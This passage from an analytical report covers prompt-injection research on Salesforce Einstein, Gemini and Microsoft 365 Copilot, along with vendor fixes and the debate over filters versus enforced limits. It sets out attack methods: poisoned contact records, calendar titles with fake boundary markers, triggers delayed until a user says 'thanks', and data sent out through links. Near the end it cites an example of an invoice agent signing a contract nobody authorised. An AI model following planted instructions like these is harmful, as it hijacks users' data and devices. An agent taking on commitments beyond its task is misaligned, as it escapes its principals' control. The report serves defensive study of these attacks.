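This allows an attack that is harder to detect and more profitable. When the company emails a customer, the message goes to the attacker's server, which decodes the alias and forwards the message to the real address. The attacker can read the message on the way or alter it, for instance by changing the bank details on an invoice. The customer still gets the email and the company still gets paid for most of its invoices, so it could take a long time for either to notice. *Pwn the Enterprise* calls the server a "Man-in-the-Middle", the usual security term for someone who secretly relays messages between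 two parties.

The attacker gets the data after the hijack, when the company itself sends ordinary email to the overwritten contacts. Einstein never has to contact an outside server or send email, so neither a check on image addresses like OpenAI's nor a rule against Einstein sending email would have stopped the theft.

Bargury claimed more for the attack than the demonstration showed. In a post on August 9 that The Decoder reproduces, he wrote that the researchers "reroute all customer interaction" through their own systems. The changed addresses would affect only messages that employees sent using the contact details in Salesforce. An employee who replied to an old email from a customer would still reach that customer, and customers' messages to the support address would arrive as usual. *Pwn the Enterprise* says that the video shows the changed contact records and that the changes reroute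 mail, but it doesn't mention an intercepted message.

On its website, Zenity called the outcome "full CRM compromise", which is also an exaggeration. The researchers changed one field in one type of record and couldn't browse the database. The employee's permissions probably limited the damage further, because Einstein searches only the records that its user may see. "All contacts" would therefore have meant all the contacts that employee could see. In a small company this could be every contact in the database, while in a large one it might be the customers of a single sales region.

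### The write action

The attack also needed an action that could edit contacts, and Einstein didn't come with one. Its built-in actions could find and summarise records, but an administrator had to add any action that changed data. Salesforce supplied a ready-made one called Update Customer Contact, which Sharbat said took two clicks to install.

*Pwn the Enterprise* describes the vulnerable group as users "who enabled an action from the asset library", Salesforce's collection of ready-made actions. This is too broad, because Salesforce offered more than 20 such actions, and one that only looked up information would not have let Einstein overwrite an address. The description also leaves out actions that companies could build themselves, some of which would have been able to edit contacts.

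Sharbat thinks companies probably add write actions but gives no figures. The guess is reasonable, since changing a phone number on request is one of the more obvious uses of an assistant in a customer database. According to Zenity Labs' *Over Permissions in Salesforce Einstein and Unexpected Consequences*, an action that an administrator adds becomes part of Einstein for the whole organisation. An administrator who let the sales team edit contacts through Einstein could therefore also have exposed the support team, whose members are more likely to ask about open cases.

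In that earlier article, Zenity also described a weakness in the administrators' control. Only an administrator can connect Einstein to a flow, which is an automated sequence of steps in Salesforce, but any employee with permission to edit flows can later change what a connected flow does. In Zenity's test, an employee without administrator rights added a step to a connected flow that listed new accounts. When a colleague next asked Einstein about new accounts, the flow returned the usual list and also sent a phishing email to a customer from the colleague's address.

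That attack needed a dishonest insider, and Zenity did not combine it with a prompt mine. But it meant that an administrator who had connected only read-only flows could not be sure they would stay read-only.

The last condition was that an employee ask both questions in the same conversation. The employee in Zenity's demonstration had no approval prompt that might have revealed the attack, unlike a developer using Cursor with its default settings. Salesforce has since used an approval prompt in another product, Agentforce Coworker, where an administrator decides whether the assistant may change records and the user confirms the action, according to Salesforce's *Give Users Access to Create and Update Records with Agentforce Coworker*. An employee who had asked about a complaint and was then asked to approve changes to customers' email addresses would have had good reason to refuse.

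### A disputed repair

On August 8, 2025, Bargury wrote that more than 90 days had passed since Zenity reported the attack to Salesforce, which dates the report to no later than about May 10. In the reply quoted in *Pwn the Enterprise*, Salesforce said that its engineers already knew of the problem and were "working to fix it", but that it does not give dates for repairs and was closing the case. Sharbat called this reaction "rather disappointing".

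SecurityWeek, citing Zenity, reported that the vendors had marked every weakness except those in ChatGPT and Copilot Studio as "won't fix". That label doesn't match Salesforce's reply, which Bargury himself published. Salesforce had closed the report but said a fix was on the way. Zenity's frustration is still understandable, because without a date the researchers couldn't know when customers would be safe.

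A Salesforce spokesperson then told SecurityWeek that the company had "fixed the specific issue on July 11, 2025" and tested the fix, and that the issue was "no longer exploitable". If so, Einstein had been safe from this attack for almost four weeks when Bargury and Sharbat presented at Black Hat.

Sharbat's article contradicts this. Its account of the disclosure ends with "As of today, the attack still works." Zenity Labs lists the article under August 14, 2025, 34 days after July 11, the date Salesforce gave for the repair.

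Both statements could have been made in good faith. Sharbat may have written the sentence earlier in the summer and not repeated the test before publication. The article gives no date for the last successful attempt and doesn't mention the July repair. For Copilot Studio, by contrast, Zenity had reported testing Microsoft's fix the day after it came out.

Salesforce may also have blocked the four cases in Zenity's report while Sharbat was using different ones. The phrase "the specific issue" is consistent with this. Salesforce has not explained what it changed. If it had stopped adding search results to the conversation, no rewording would have helped an attacker, but employees could no longer have asked follow-up questions. A better filter would have let employees keep asking them, but a new wording might still have got past it.

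Salesforce's statement to Morgan points towards the filter. The company said it had "implemented layered, preventive controls designed to mitigate prompt injection risks", but it gave no date and did not claim that the attack had become impossible. The rest of the statement is almost word for word what SecurityWeek printed, so the softer language may have been deliberate, though it isn't clear which statement came first. The Decoder also reported that the flaw was fixed, but it was repeating what Salesforce had told SecurityWeek.

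A dated test of the original four cases on the repaired product would settle the question, but neither Zenity nor Salesforce seems to have published one. In *RSA Conference 2026*, an announcement for a security conference in San Francisco, Zenity said that Bargury would demonstrate zero-click attacks on March 23, 2026, and named Einstein among the targets. This suggests that Zenity still regarded Einstein as open to attack seven months after Sharbat's article. But the announcement doesn't identify the attack, so Bargury could have been planning to show either a recording from 2025 or a new method.

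Administrators could protect their contacts by removing every Einstein action that could edit a contact, including any flow with such a step. A prompt mine could still make Einstein give false answers, but it could no longer change the contacts' addresses. Employees would have to update customers' details by hand, as they had before Einstein.

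## Emails and calendar invitations that turned Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot on their users (August 2025)

Google Calendar can add a stranger's invitation to a user's calendar before the user responds. When the user then asks Google's assistant, Gemini, about upcoming events, it also reads the invitation's title. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used such titles to make Gemini delete appointments, leak information, start a video call and control devices in an apartment. They presented the work at Black Hat and then at DEF CON on August 10. Ben Nassi works at Tel Aviv University, Stav Cohen at the Technion in Haifa and Or Yair at the security company SafeBreach.

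The victim in the study is a private individual who uses Gemini for email, appointments and household devices. Zenity's attacks on Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, presented the same week, targeted employees. The attacks changed the assistant's answers, and the damage occurred when the user acted on them.

### From an invitation to the conversation

Gemini divides its work among several agents. A main model, the orchestrator, responds to the user, plans the steps and calls separate agents for Calendar, Gmail, Google Home and other services, each with its own tools. If the user asks what is on their calendar this week, the Calendar agent fetches the events, including their titles, and returns them to the orchestrator.

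The researchers began their invitation titles with markers that imitated the end of the list of events. They then wrote an instruction in plain English, as if it came from the user, and finished with a marker that imitated the start of the user's next message. Sharbat's document for ChatGPT used the same kind of false boundary.

The title is ordinary visible text, but the user may never see it. According to Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack*, the display shows only five events and hides a sixth behind a "Show more" button, but Gemini still processes its title. An attacker can therefore send several harmless invitations to push the harmful one out of view. The cases planted in Einstein were hidden in much the same way.

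A setting determines whether a stranger's invitation reaches the calendar. Users can accept invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after responding by email. Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google's office software, claimed that the researchers had changed the default, according to WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025). The researchers replied that some of the attacks also worked through the subject of an email or the title of a document.

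That only partly answers Wen. The paper describes email versions of the video-call attack and the email-subject leak, but the home-device attacks it describes all used invitations. With the stricter known-senders setting, the attacker would need to be someone the victim had dealt with before. Nassi and colleagues point out that some attackers would be, such as a spouse or boss who wants to know where the victim is.

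### Waiting for "thanks"

Google had tried to stop one agent from triggering another. Only the orchestrator could launch an agent, and it received an agent's output but not the rest of the text the agent was working with. Google also prevented planted text from immediately starting an unrelated agent, according to SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), so a title containing an instruction to open the windows right away would have failed.

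The researchers got round this with Rehberger's delayed tool invocation. In the event title, they instructed Gemini to wait until the user typed a word such as "thanks" or "great". When the user thanked Gemini for listing the week's events, the orchestrator called the Google Home agent.

The Calendar agent has no tool for opening windows, but the attack only required it to pass the event title to the orchestrator, which can call every other agent. Google couldn't keep titles from reaching the orchestrator without also stopping Gemini from answering questions about the calendar.

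Many people thank an assistant out of habit, and an attacker can choose a trigger that is even more likely to occur. For the deleted appointment, the researchers made any English word of more than two letters the trigger. According to WIRED, in one version of the video call the user only had to answer "no" to Gemini's question about whether it could do anything else.

### What the hijacked assistant did

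Some of the attacks changed only what Gemini said. One made Google Assistant, the voice assistant that runs on Gemini, read out a false medical diagnosis followed by abuse. In another, when the user thanked Gemini, it recommended investing in a Kickstarter project and gave a link.

Deleting an appointment required only the Calendar agent, which can remove events as well as list them. In the demonstration, it deleted one at random. The researchers added false events the same way.

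In an apartment in Tel Aviv, the researchers turned the lights on and off, started the boiler and opened the "windows", which WIRED describes as smart shutters that rolled up over four windows. The researchers believe this was the first attack on a generative AI system to have physical consequences.

On Android phones, Gemini also has a Utilities agent that can open web addresses and other apps. A planted title made the agent open a page on the researchers' server, which revealed the phone's IP address and therefore its approximate location. The page also started downloading a file to the phone. Another title made the agent open a Zoom link, and the phone joined the attacker's meeting and streamed video of the user.

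The researchers used two invitations to steal data. The first contained instructions for Gemini to add the names of the day's events to a web address and show it as a "source" whenever the user asked about the calendar. The second contained instructions to open that address when the user said "thanks". The server at that address logged the titles of six meetings. The same method leaked the subject of one message when the researchers used an email instead of invitations. The ChatGPT attack had needed an image to send data out, but here the phone's browser sent it. An attentive user might have wondered about the strange address in Gemini's answer.

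The paper lists 14 attack scenarios, but the researchers did not carry out all of them. One is planting false entries in Gemini's long-term memory, for which they credit Rehberger's earlier demonstration. SafeBreach later acknowledged that the team's own delayed instructions had not got Gemini to save anything there. Another is a worm that, according to the paper, attackers could build from the email leak to steal a victim's contacts and email them the payload.

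### How the researchers scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted their scoring method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. The method combines impact with likelihood. To score impact, they rated the possible damage to the victim's money, daily life, safety and privacy, and kept the worst of the four ratings. To score likelihood, they rated six factors from zero to three and took the average. Four factors cover the equipment, skill, advance knowledge and preparation time the attacker needs. The other two are how often an opportunity arises and how much the victim has to do.

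Nearly all the attacks scored 2.5 for likelihood, and any score of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". The score is the average of the points in parentheses here. The attacker needs a laptop (3), the skills of a computing graduate (2), the victim's email address (2) and less than a day to prepare (3). The attack can happen at any time (3) and starts with a common request (2).

A grid then converts impact and likelihood into a risk level. The last column below gives the researchers' second estimate, which assumes the developer has adopted a set of defences they propose.

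| Outcome | Risk | Risk with the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Video call, opened windows, stolen emails, worm | Critical | Medium |
| Phishing, stolen meeting details | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive messages, boiler, lights, location | High | Low |
| Spam, deleted events, downloaded file | Medium | Very low |
| False memories | Low | Very low |

The paper's best-known figure is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but its own list puts ten of 14 in that range, or 71%. The researchers may have counted the video call twice, because they carried it out by both invitation and email. That would give 11 of 15, or 73%. The abstract of their second talk, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (DEF CON, 2025), does mention 15 attacks.

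Either way, the 73% figure is a share of the outcomes the researchers chose to list, not of attacks that would succeed or users who were in danger. "Very likely" is also misleading, because the six factors measure how easy an attack is to attempt. They leave out how often Gemini follows the planted instructions and how many people are attempting attacks.

Some of the impact ratings go beyond what the researchers demonstrated. They rated email theft as critical, though they took only one subject line, and gave the same rating to a worm they only described. The critical rating for the windows is fairly well supported because it was based on privacy. Someone outside could photograph the resident through a window with raised shutters. The concern raised in the paper about burglars climbing in doesn't fit shutters very well, but it led only to a "severe" rating for safety.

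### The lower score

The last column is based on the researchers' estimate of how much harder the attacks would become if a developer combined five defences. The researchers didn't test Google's repairs, although the paper's abstract refers to "deployed mitigations".

Two of these would separate the agents' contexts more strictly and limit how many agents or tools one request can set off. A third would use fixed rules to look for suspicious text, such as the @ sign that calls an agent by name. Another would make the assistant ask the user before it acts on outside data. The most unusual would have the assistant work out what it would do with and without the outside text, and ask the user to confirm if the two differ. In the attack that had Gemini open the windows, this comparison would have shown that a user who says "thanks" doesn't normally want the windows opened.

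The researchers assumed that an attacker facing all five would need expertise in AI, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of work. That assumption lowers the average score to 1.17, just below the 1.2 threshold at which an attack becomes "moderately likely". One more point on any of the six factors would push the average above the threshold and return the six outcomes now rated medium to high. The reduction in risk is believable, but the exact levels depend on guesses about an attack that nobody had yet tried.

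### Google's repairs

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on February 22, 2025. Google asked for 90 days to deal with them, which would have ended on May 23, and met the team by video on March 6. On June 13 it published Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), which thanks all three researchers and describes five defences:

- Classifiers look for planted instructions in emails and files and remove the affected content before Gemini answers.
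- Reminders placed around outside content tell the model to keep to the user's task.
- Gemini doesn't load images from outside addresses, and it removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service considers unsafe.
- The user has to confirm certain risky actions, which can include deleting a calendar event.
- A notice tells the user when Gemini has blocked an attack.

Google had also trained its Gemini 2.5 models on examples of such attacks. The study covered older models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro.

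Tom's Hardware noted that it was unclear when Google had introduced each defence between February and June. Google was still rolling out the classifiers on June 13. On June 26, it asked the researchers to include a statement in their paper saying that it had deployed the defences to all users before the disclosure.

In the full statement, Google said that it now asked users to confirm risky operations that involved their Workspace data, crossed from one application to another or controlled a device. This is the most direct defense against the attacks on the apartment and the phone. A user who said "thanks" and was then asked whether to open the windows would have a good chance of noticing that something was wrong.

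Google also said it had rerun the researchers' prompts with many variations, but it gave no success rates. It called the attack scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on its live products. Wen told WIRED that the research had "accelerated" the new defences.

Some outside evidence suggests that the repairs worked against the original trick. SafeBreach reports that Gemini refused every time Yair later tried to hide an instruction to open the window when the user said "yes" or "thanks". But Yair soon found another way to obtain the user's apparent consent, and reported it to Google on August 17, a week after the DEF CON talk.

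### Wrong bank details and a phishing link

In Zenity's attacks on Gemini, which didn't need a second agent, the attacker sends an email or a calendar invitation with a payload that takes effect when the user asks Gemini something specific, such as to summarise their email. The attacker then controls Gemini's answer.

*Pwn the Enterprise* lists two videos. In one, the user asks Gemini for a summary, and Gemini persuades them to click on a phishing link. In the other, the user asks for a supplier's routing details, the numbers needed to pay it, and Gemini gives the attacker's instead. (SecurityWeek describes the account as a customer's, but a supplier's would be more useful to a thief, because companies pay their suppliers.) Bargury presented both as the previous year's attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, now working on Gemini.

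He also reported that the old attacks still worked on Copilot itself. The video shows an email from an outside account that makes Copilot answer "summarize my emails" with a phishing link, even though the user never interacted with the email. In the introduction, Bargury promises an attack through the calendar instead, "for diversity", so the researchers may have shown something different on stage.

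On its website, Zenity also claimed that attackers could use Teams messages and shared documents to copy a user's past Copilot chats. *Pwn the Enterprise* lists no video of this. It describes exactly the same "capabilities" for Copilot as for Gemini, meaning that the attacker controls the assistant's behaviour and the information it gives the user.

### Half a click

The Gemini attacks begin with the same sort of request as the Cursor and Einstein attacks that Zenity labelled zero-click. Zenity called the Gemini attacks one-click because the user still has to follow the link or send the money. Black Hat's abstract of the talk also refers to "one bad click by the victim".

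Nassi and colleagues called their attacks "1/2-click" because some people would count the user's question about the calendar as a click, while others would ignore it as something people do several times a day. By Zenity's test, the attack that opened the windows would be zero-click, since neither asking about the week's events nor saying "thanks" is ill-advised. The half-click label makes the need for a user clearer, but it would put an attack that opens the windows by itself in the same class as one that only shows a phishing link.

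Zenity's label fits the phishing link better than the bank details. An employee who asks the company's assistant for a supplier's account number and then pays it hasn't clicked on anything suspicious. The employee's mistake, if it is one, is not checking the number elsewhere. A company that confirms new bank details by telephone could still stop the payment, but Einstein had changed the customer records before anyone could check.

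This difference also affects which of Google's defences can help. Asking for confirmation protects against unwanted actions, but not against false answers. Removing unsafe links may stop the phishing attack, but not the false bank details, which contain no link. To block those details, Google depended on its classifiers and on the model's ability to ignore the planted text.

### Closed reports

*Pwn the Enterprise* lists the Gemini report as "ticket closed" after more than 90 days. Google must therefore have received the report by about mid-May, before publishing its list of defences. SecurityWeek, relying on Zenity, included it among the reports listed as "won't fix".

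Google then told SecurityWeek that it had "recently deployed new, layered defenses that fix this type of issue", and that attackers rarely used the technique. The two accounts may be compatible, because Google could have closed Zenity's report without a specific repair and still considered the problem solved by general defences against planted instructions.

Bargury's and Google's accounts are harder to reconcile on whether the attacks still worked. Bargury wrote that they "work today" in a preview he had circulated the week before, well after Google described its defences in June. Google's statement gives no date for the fix and doesn't mention a test of Zenity's emails. The word "fix" is also stronger than what Wen told WIRED about prompt injection, that "it's going to be with us for a while".

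Zenity is the only source for Microsoft's response on Microsoft 365 Copilot. It listed that report, like the Gemini one, as closed after more than 90 days. SecurityWeek printed replies from Google and Salesforce but none from Microsoft. After EchoLeak, a Microsoft spokesperson had told Fortune (2025) that the company was adding more layers of defence to its products. If Bargury's account is right, two months later an outsider could still use an email to put a phishing link in Copilot's answer, as Zenity had first shown in 2024.

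## The argument over filters and enforced limits (August 2025 to 2026)

By August 2025 Microsoft had apparently fixed Copilot Studio with a classifier, and Google was using classifiers, among other defences, to keep planted instructions away from Gemini. Michael Bargury thought this was the wrong kind of fix. In *Pwn the Enterprise* he wrote that the main point of the Black Hat talk was defence, and that the industry was going wrong by "believing AI will solve it".

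### Bargury's case

Bargury's July essay for Zenity Labs divides defences into soft boundaries, which rely on a model or a statistical filter, and hard ones, which ordinary software enforces. Safety training, standing instructions to the model and classifiers that scan incoming documents are all soft. Bargury grants that soft boundaries usually work, but hackers look for the exceptions. A virtual machine, which confines a program to a simulated computer, is one hard boundary.

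His argument starts from the claim that models can't reliably tell data from instructions. In ordinary web software, a programmer can trace what a visitor types from the form to the database and check that every path passes through a function that makes the text harmless. Nobody can trace text through a language model this way. If an assistant reads a document and then searches the web, an observer can't tell whether the document prompted the search or supplied its terms.

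A filter placed in front of the model learns from examples and is best at stopping text that resembles them. Zenity compares this with malware, where adding one more sample to a blocklist doesn't solve the problem. An attacker can put the same request in another language or tone, or hide it behind another subject. Bargury concludes that every soft boundary has some input that gets past it, and that finding such an input doesn't amount to finding a bug.

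A filter can make theft rarer, but it can't limit how much a successful attacker takes. If it stops 99 emails out of 100, the one that gets through can still expose everything the agent can access. Only a limit outside the model can cap that exposure, and SC Media reported that Bargury advised the audience to "use hard boundaries".

### The same advice from Nvidia and NCC Group

Two other talks at the conference reached much the same conclusion. Rich Harang, who presented Nvidia's attacks on Cursor with Rebecca Lynch, gave designers three rules. The first was to assume prompt injection and design the system to stay safe even when an attacker controls the model. The second was that if the model can see something, the attacker can use it. The third was "once tainted, always untrusted", meaning that after a model has read a stranger's text, designers should not trust anything it produces.

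In their slides, Lynch and Harang turn these rules into fairly specific advice. Developers should keep sensitive data apart from untrusted data for as long as possible, strip links from a model's output, and run any code the model writes where it can't reach private data or the network. They should also give agents no more autonomy than the work needs. If an agent follows a fixed chain of steps, its developer knows in advance how data will flow. If it can loop back and choose its next step, the number of possible paths grows exponentially, which makes untrusted text much harder to trace.

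David Brauchler of the security consultancy NCC Group called eliminating prompt injection "a lost cause" in the abstract of *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* (2025). His main rule is to trust a model only as far as the least trusted text it has read. Under this rule, an agent that can delete accounts on its user's orders should lose that ability as soon as it opens a stranger's message.

On its own, that rule would severely limit most office assistants, so Brauchler splits the work between two models. In the example on the slides, a shopper says they need a raincoat. One model reads the product reviews, which anyone can write, and recommends coat number 33, but it can't buy anything. The other model can make purchases but never sees the reviews, only a placeholder and the coat's number. The shopper confirms the order before the second model buys the coat. A malicious review might get the shopper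 a bad raincoat, but it can't make the second model delete the account, because a product number can't contain instructions.

Brauchler claims in the abstract that such patterns "completely mitigate" these attacks. That is too strong even for the raincoat example, since the attacker can still influence which coat the shopper sees. The design limits the damage to a choice among products, which is what Bargury's argument requires.

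### How well filters hold

Ye and colleagues' experiments give good support to the claim that models confuse data with orders, but "can't reliably" covers a wide range of failure rates, and most of the attacks known to OpenAI fail. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, facing automated attackers in coding tasks. The attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

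Those numbers support Bargury's argument, though not his word "always". If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The actual figure is much lower, presumably because some test cases were far harder than others. Still, a defence that fails in most cases within a hundred tries offers little reassurance to a company that receives thousands of emails.

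Filters and similar defences also do worse against attackers who study them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with ones that revised the payload based on the agent's responses. On a small open model, the success rate of the best attack, averaged across several defences, rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) put far more effort into each attack and got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. For most of these defences, the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

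One of the 12 was Spotlighting, a Microsoft technique that marks or encodes outside text so the model can recognise it. Narisetty and colleagues report that the adaptive attacks beat it more than 95% of the time.

In these tests, though, the attacker could see what happened and try again. Zenity could do the same with its Copilot Studio agent, which emailed its answers back, and anyone can practise on their own copy of Cursor. An outsider writing to a company's private agent may get no reply, and each failed attempt risks alerting the security team, so it is harder for them to keep rephrasing an attack until it works.

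Google's strongest argument, made in June 2025, is that its layers of defence raise the "difficulty, expense, and complexity" of an attack and push attackers towards methods that are easier to detect. Google also tries to anticipate reworded attacks. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how Google collects new attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, generates variants, and retrains its classifiers on the results. A classifier trained this way may catch wordings nobody has used yet, although the variants are still based on attacks Google knows about. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, but gives no figures.

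Google and Bargury are partly talking about different things. Making attacks harder reduces how many succeed, which may be enough for an assistant with little access. But an attacker still gains just as much from each success, and so has good reason to make the extra effort against an agent that can read a whole customer database.

Bargury does mention that a sufficiently intelligent model might enforce soft boundaries strictly. OpenAI expects that a "maximally intelligent" model would resist manipulation better than a human employee, but adds that using one won't always be feasible or worth the cost. Matching a good employee wouldn't be enough either, because even good employees get fooled, which is why companies cap the refunds their support staff can give.

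### Hard limits that failed

The evidence most awkward for Bargury's position comes from his own essay. It gives three examples of hard boundaries in AI products: ChatGPT's check on image addresses, Einstein's practice of not letting the model read search results, and Microsoft 365 Copilot's refusal to display images. He acknowledged that someone might bypass each of them. His team bypassed the first two, and Aim Security had already bypassed an earlier version of the third with EchoLeak.

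In these cases, the software mostly did what its programmers had written, but the rule they had chosen didn't cover the whole danger. This doesn't quite fit Bargury's theory that hard boundaries fail through software bugs. After the conference, Perplexity also chose too narrow a rule for its AI browser, Comet, which could be hijacked into opening files on the user's computer. Perplexity blocked addresses beginning with "file://", and Zenity got around the block by adding a prefix. Perplexity blocked the prefix the same day.

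| Product | Rule that failed | Rule that would have stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Load images from addresses that pass a safety check, apparently including any on a trusted domain | Load only exact addresses that existed before the conversation |
| Einstein | Hide search results from the model for one turn | Hide them whenever the model can edit records |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Remove images written in the usual notation | Remove outside images in any notation |
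| Comet | Block addresses that begin with "file://" | Block every route to local files |

These failures show that a limit can fail even when software enforces it. They don't make filters a better defense, because a corrected hard limit can block a route however the attack is worded, as OpenAI's stricter address check did, while retraining a filter can't guarantee that.

Google counts "regex takedowns", which block text matching a set pattern, among its deterministic defences. They are quick to deploy, but an attacker can evade them by changing a few words, as with a classifier. A rule that limits the agent's actions is therefore more useful than one that filters text, even if ordinary software enforces both.

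It is hard to make the rule broad enough because data can leave in so many ways. Microsoft (2025) describes a covert channel in which an attacker can observe whether an agent called a tool. The payload can then leak one bit of a secret by telling the agent to call the tool or not, depending on that bit. Narisetty and colleagues reviewed seven designs that enforce hard limits and found that most controlled actions well but handled data theft and hidden channels poorly. The designs also depend on correct labels. They usually treat whatever the user types as trusted, so if a user pastes in a stranger's text, that text is wrongly labelled as trusted too.

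Enforced limits cannot prevent some harm, such as the false bank details from Gemini, because the assistant takes no action that a rule could block. In their slides, Lynch and Harang advise accepting the risk of misinformation and reducing it by showing sources and educating users.

### What the limits cost

Bargury concedes that hard boundaries "nerf the agent" and compares them to a surgeon removing a whole organ as a precaution. Zenity Labs says Einstein's design deliberately sacrifices usability for security. How much usability must be given up depends heavily on the design.

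CaMeL, one of the best-known designs, uses two models, much like Brauchler's. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that a planning model turns the user's request into a short program, and a second, quarantined model reads the untrusted material but can't change the program's steps. In the building firm's case, the planning model would write the program for summarising invoices before either model read one. The hidden paragraph could spoil the summary, but it couldn't add a search for supplier contracts. CaMeL also records where each piece of data came from and checks that origin before a tool uses the data.

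On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it was built to stop succeeded. It used nearly three times as much text, which makes each task slower and more expensive. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest and likely to shrink as models get better at planning.

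Progent, another design, checks each tool call against a list of rules. Its developers reported that it cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open model, and the success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an attack with Progent's rules in mind, which did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They treat this result cautiously because they used one weak model and one handwritten attack. They also warn that researchers have tested most hard designs only against fixed attacks, the same kind of testing that made the filters look effective.

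*INFUSE* (2026) found nearly the opposite. It adapted CaMeL's central idea and Progent to agents that run commands on a computer, and neither clearly reduced successful attacks. Progent also cut the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which *INFUSE* measured it. The only added defence that measurably helped was inside the model, which Bargury would call soft.

This is a real problem for anyone who hopes to buy a hard boundary that works without further setup. It is weaker evidence against the principle of hard boundaries, because *INFUSE* tested a simplified version of CaMeL and limits its conclusions to its own adaptations. A likely explanation is that commands are hard to police. A rule that lets a coding agent install software and run tests still leaves an attacker many options. By contrast, a rule that an email tool can write only to colleagues is short and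 hard to misread, and it would have protected Zenity's Copilot Studio agent without interfering with its work.

### Competition and commercial interest

Bargury blames competition for the shortage of such rules. According to his essay, Anthropic had been reluctant to let Claude browse the web, Microsoft had removed links from Copilot's answers, and OpenAI had kept Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, in a separate experimental product. By July 2025, he wrote, "market pressure for adoption" had helped remove all three limits.

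The limits did loosen. Zenity's August video of Copilot answering with a phishing link, for example, would have been impossible if Copilot had still removed every link. But the essay offers no evidence about the companies' motives, and they may simply have become more confident in their other defences. Since then, vendors have tightened some limits and loosened others. OpenAI tightened its address check, and Cursor added an optional limit on reading outside files. But Cursor's recommended mode also replaces an enforced limit with a filter, by letting a classifier approve calls that used to need a person's approval by default.

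Zenity sells protection for AI agents, so it benefits when companies distrust the vendors' built-in defences. One of its sales pages, which offers "inline" protection for Copilot Studio, describes the Black Hat demonstration as an attack on a "misconfigured agent". There Zenity blames the customer's settings, which it offers to help with, but in its research article it puts more of the blame on Microsoft's platform. Its 2026 article on Comet, in which it argues that boundaries should come first and guardrails second, ends with an invitation to book a product demonstration.

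The other speakers also had commercial interests. NCC Group sells security reviews, and NVIDIA recommends its own NeMo Guardrails alongside its advice to assume prompt injection. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has nothing to sell, and as Zenity notes, it also tells designers to focus on deterministic safeguards that constrain a model's actions. Bargury's argument is also partly against his company's interest, because customers would have less need for Zenity if Microsoft and OpenAI built good limits into their products.

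### What the vendors recommend in 2026

Vendors now accept most of Bargury's conclusion in their guidance. Microsoft drew the same distinction in July 2025, the month of his essay, calling the two kinds of defence "probabilistic" and "deterministic". It prefers deterministic defences for their "hard guarantees" but says they aren't always possible. For instance, nobody has found a deterministic way to detect a planted instruction. Microsoft therefore aims to design systems in which a successful injection does no harm, by restricting what an assistant can read, blocking known ways to send data out and asking the user before risky actions.

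In January 2026 Microsoft wrote that Defender treats every tool call by a Copilot Studio agent as a high-risk event, although Defender's check is a soft boundary. In separate guidance for developers, Microsoft recommends assuming that some injections will succeed and giving agents only privileges that they lose after each use.

Google puts more weight on constant updating. Gavish writes that prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on." Google's deterministic defences include user confirmation, the removal of unsafe links and rules about which tools an agent can use in sequence. A central policy engine manages them, so Google can change a rule faster than it can retrain a model. The rules on tool sequences address the weakness that let a calendar entry open the shutters in Tel Aviv. But Gavish presents hard and soft defences as complementary and doesn't say which must hold if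 the other fails.

OpenAI has moved closest to Bargury's position. In December 2025, according to The Decoder, it still called deterministic guarantees "challenging" and was counting on finding attacks and responding quickly. By March 2026 it was warning that "AI firewalls", which sort incoming text into safe and malicious, usually miss well-developed attacks. It argued that detecting such an attack is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

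OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security chiefs published in August, goes further. It advises them to treat everything an agent retrieves as untrusted and to ask what is the worst the agent could do before someone or something else has to decide. OpenAI calls this the "maximum completed effect", which is close to what Bargury means by capping the damage. The guide says limits should be as close as possible to what they protect, so a payment system should enforce its own spending threshold instead of relying on the agent to respect one. It treats checks by a reviewing model as advisory and says they should "never be the only protection" against something that mustn't happen automatically.

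The guide's example of an invoice agent shows why a spending threshold isn't enough. The agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to expire and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The supplier is approved and the price is within the limit, but nobody has authorised the agent to sign a new contract. OpenAI therefore recommends tying an agent's authority to its task and requiring separate approval for a new commitment. The example involves no attacker, which is a further argument for hard limits, because they also work when the model makes a mistake on its own.

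OpenAI leaves customers to decide which data an agent can open, what authority it has and when a person must approve an action, even when OpenAI or another provider runs the agent. The guide also warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can drive employees to unsupervised tools. It advises companies to give an agent a narrow purpose at first and widen its access only when they have evidence that the limits work.

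## Whether the repairs held (September 2025 to December 2026)

After August 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot Studio seem to have resisted Zenity's original attacks but remained open to similar ones. Zenity reported that its payloads no longer worked on either product, and none of the later attacks described here reused them. But researchers continued to plant text through emails, files and web forms, and the agents they hijacked still sent data out in web addresses and emails. The same thing happened with Salesforce's agents.

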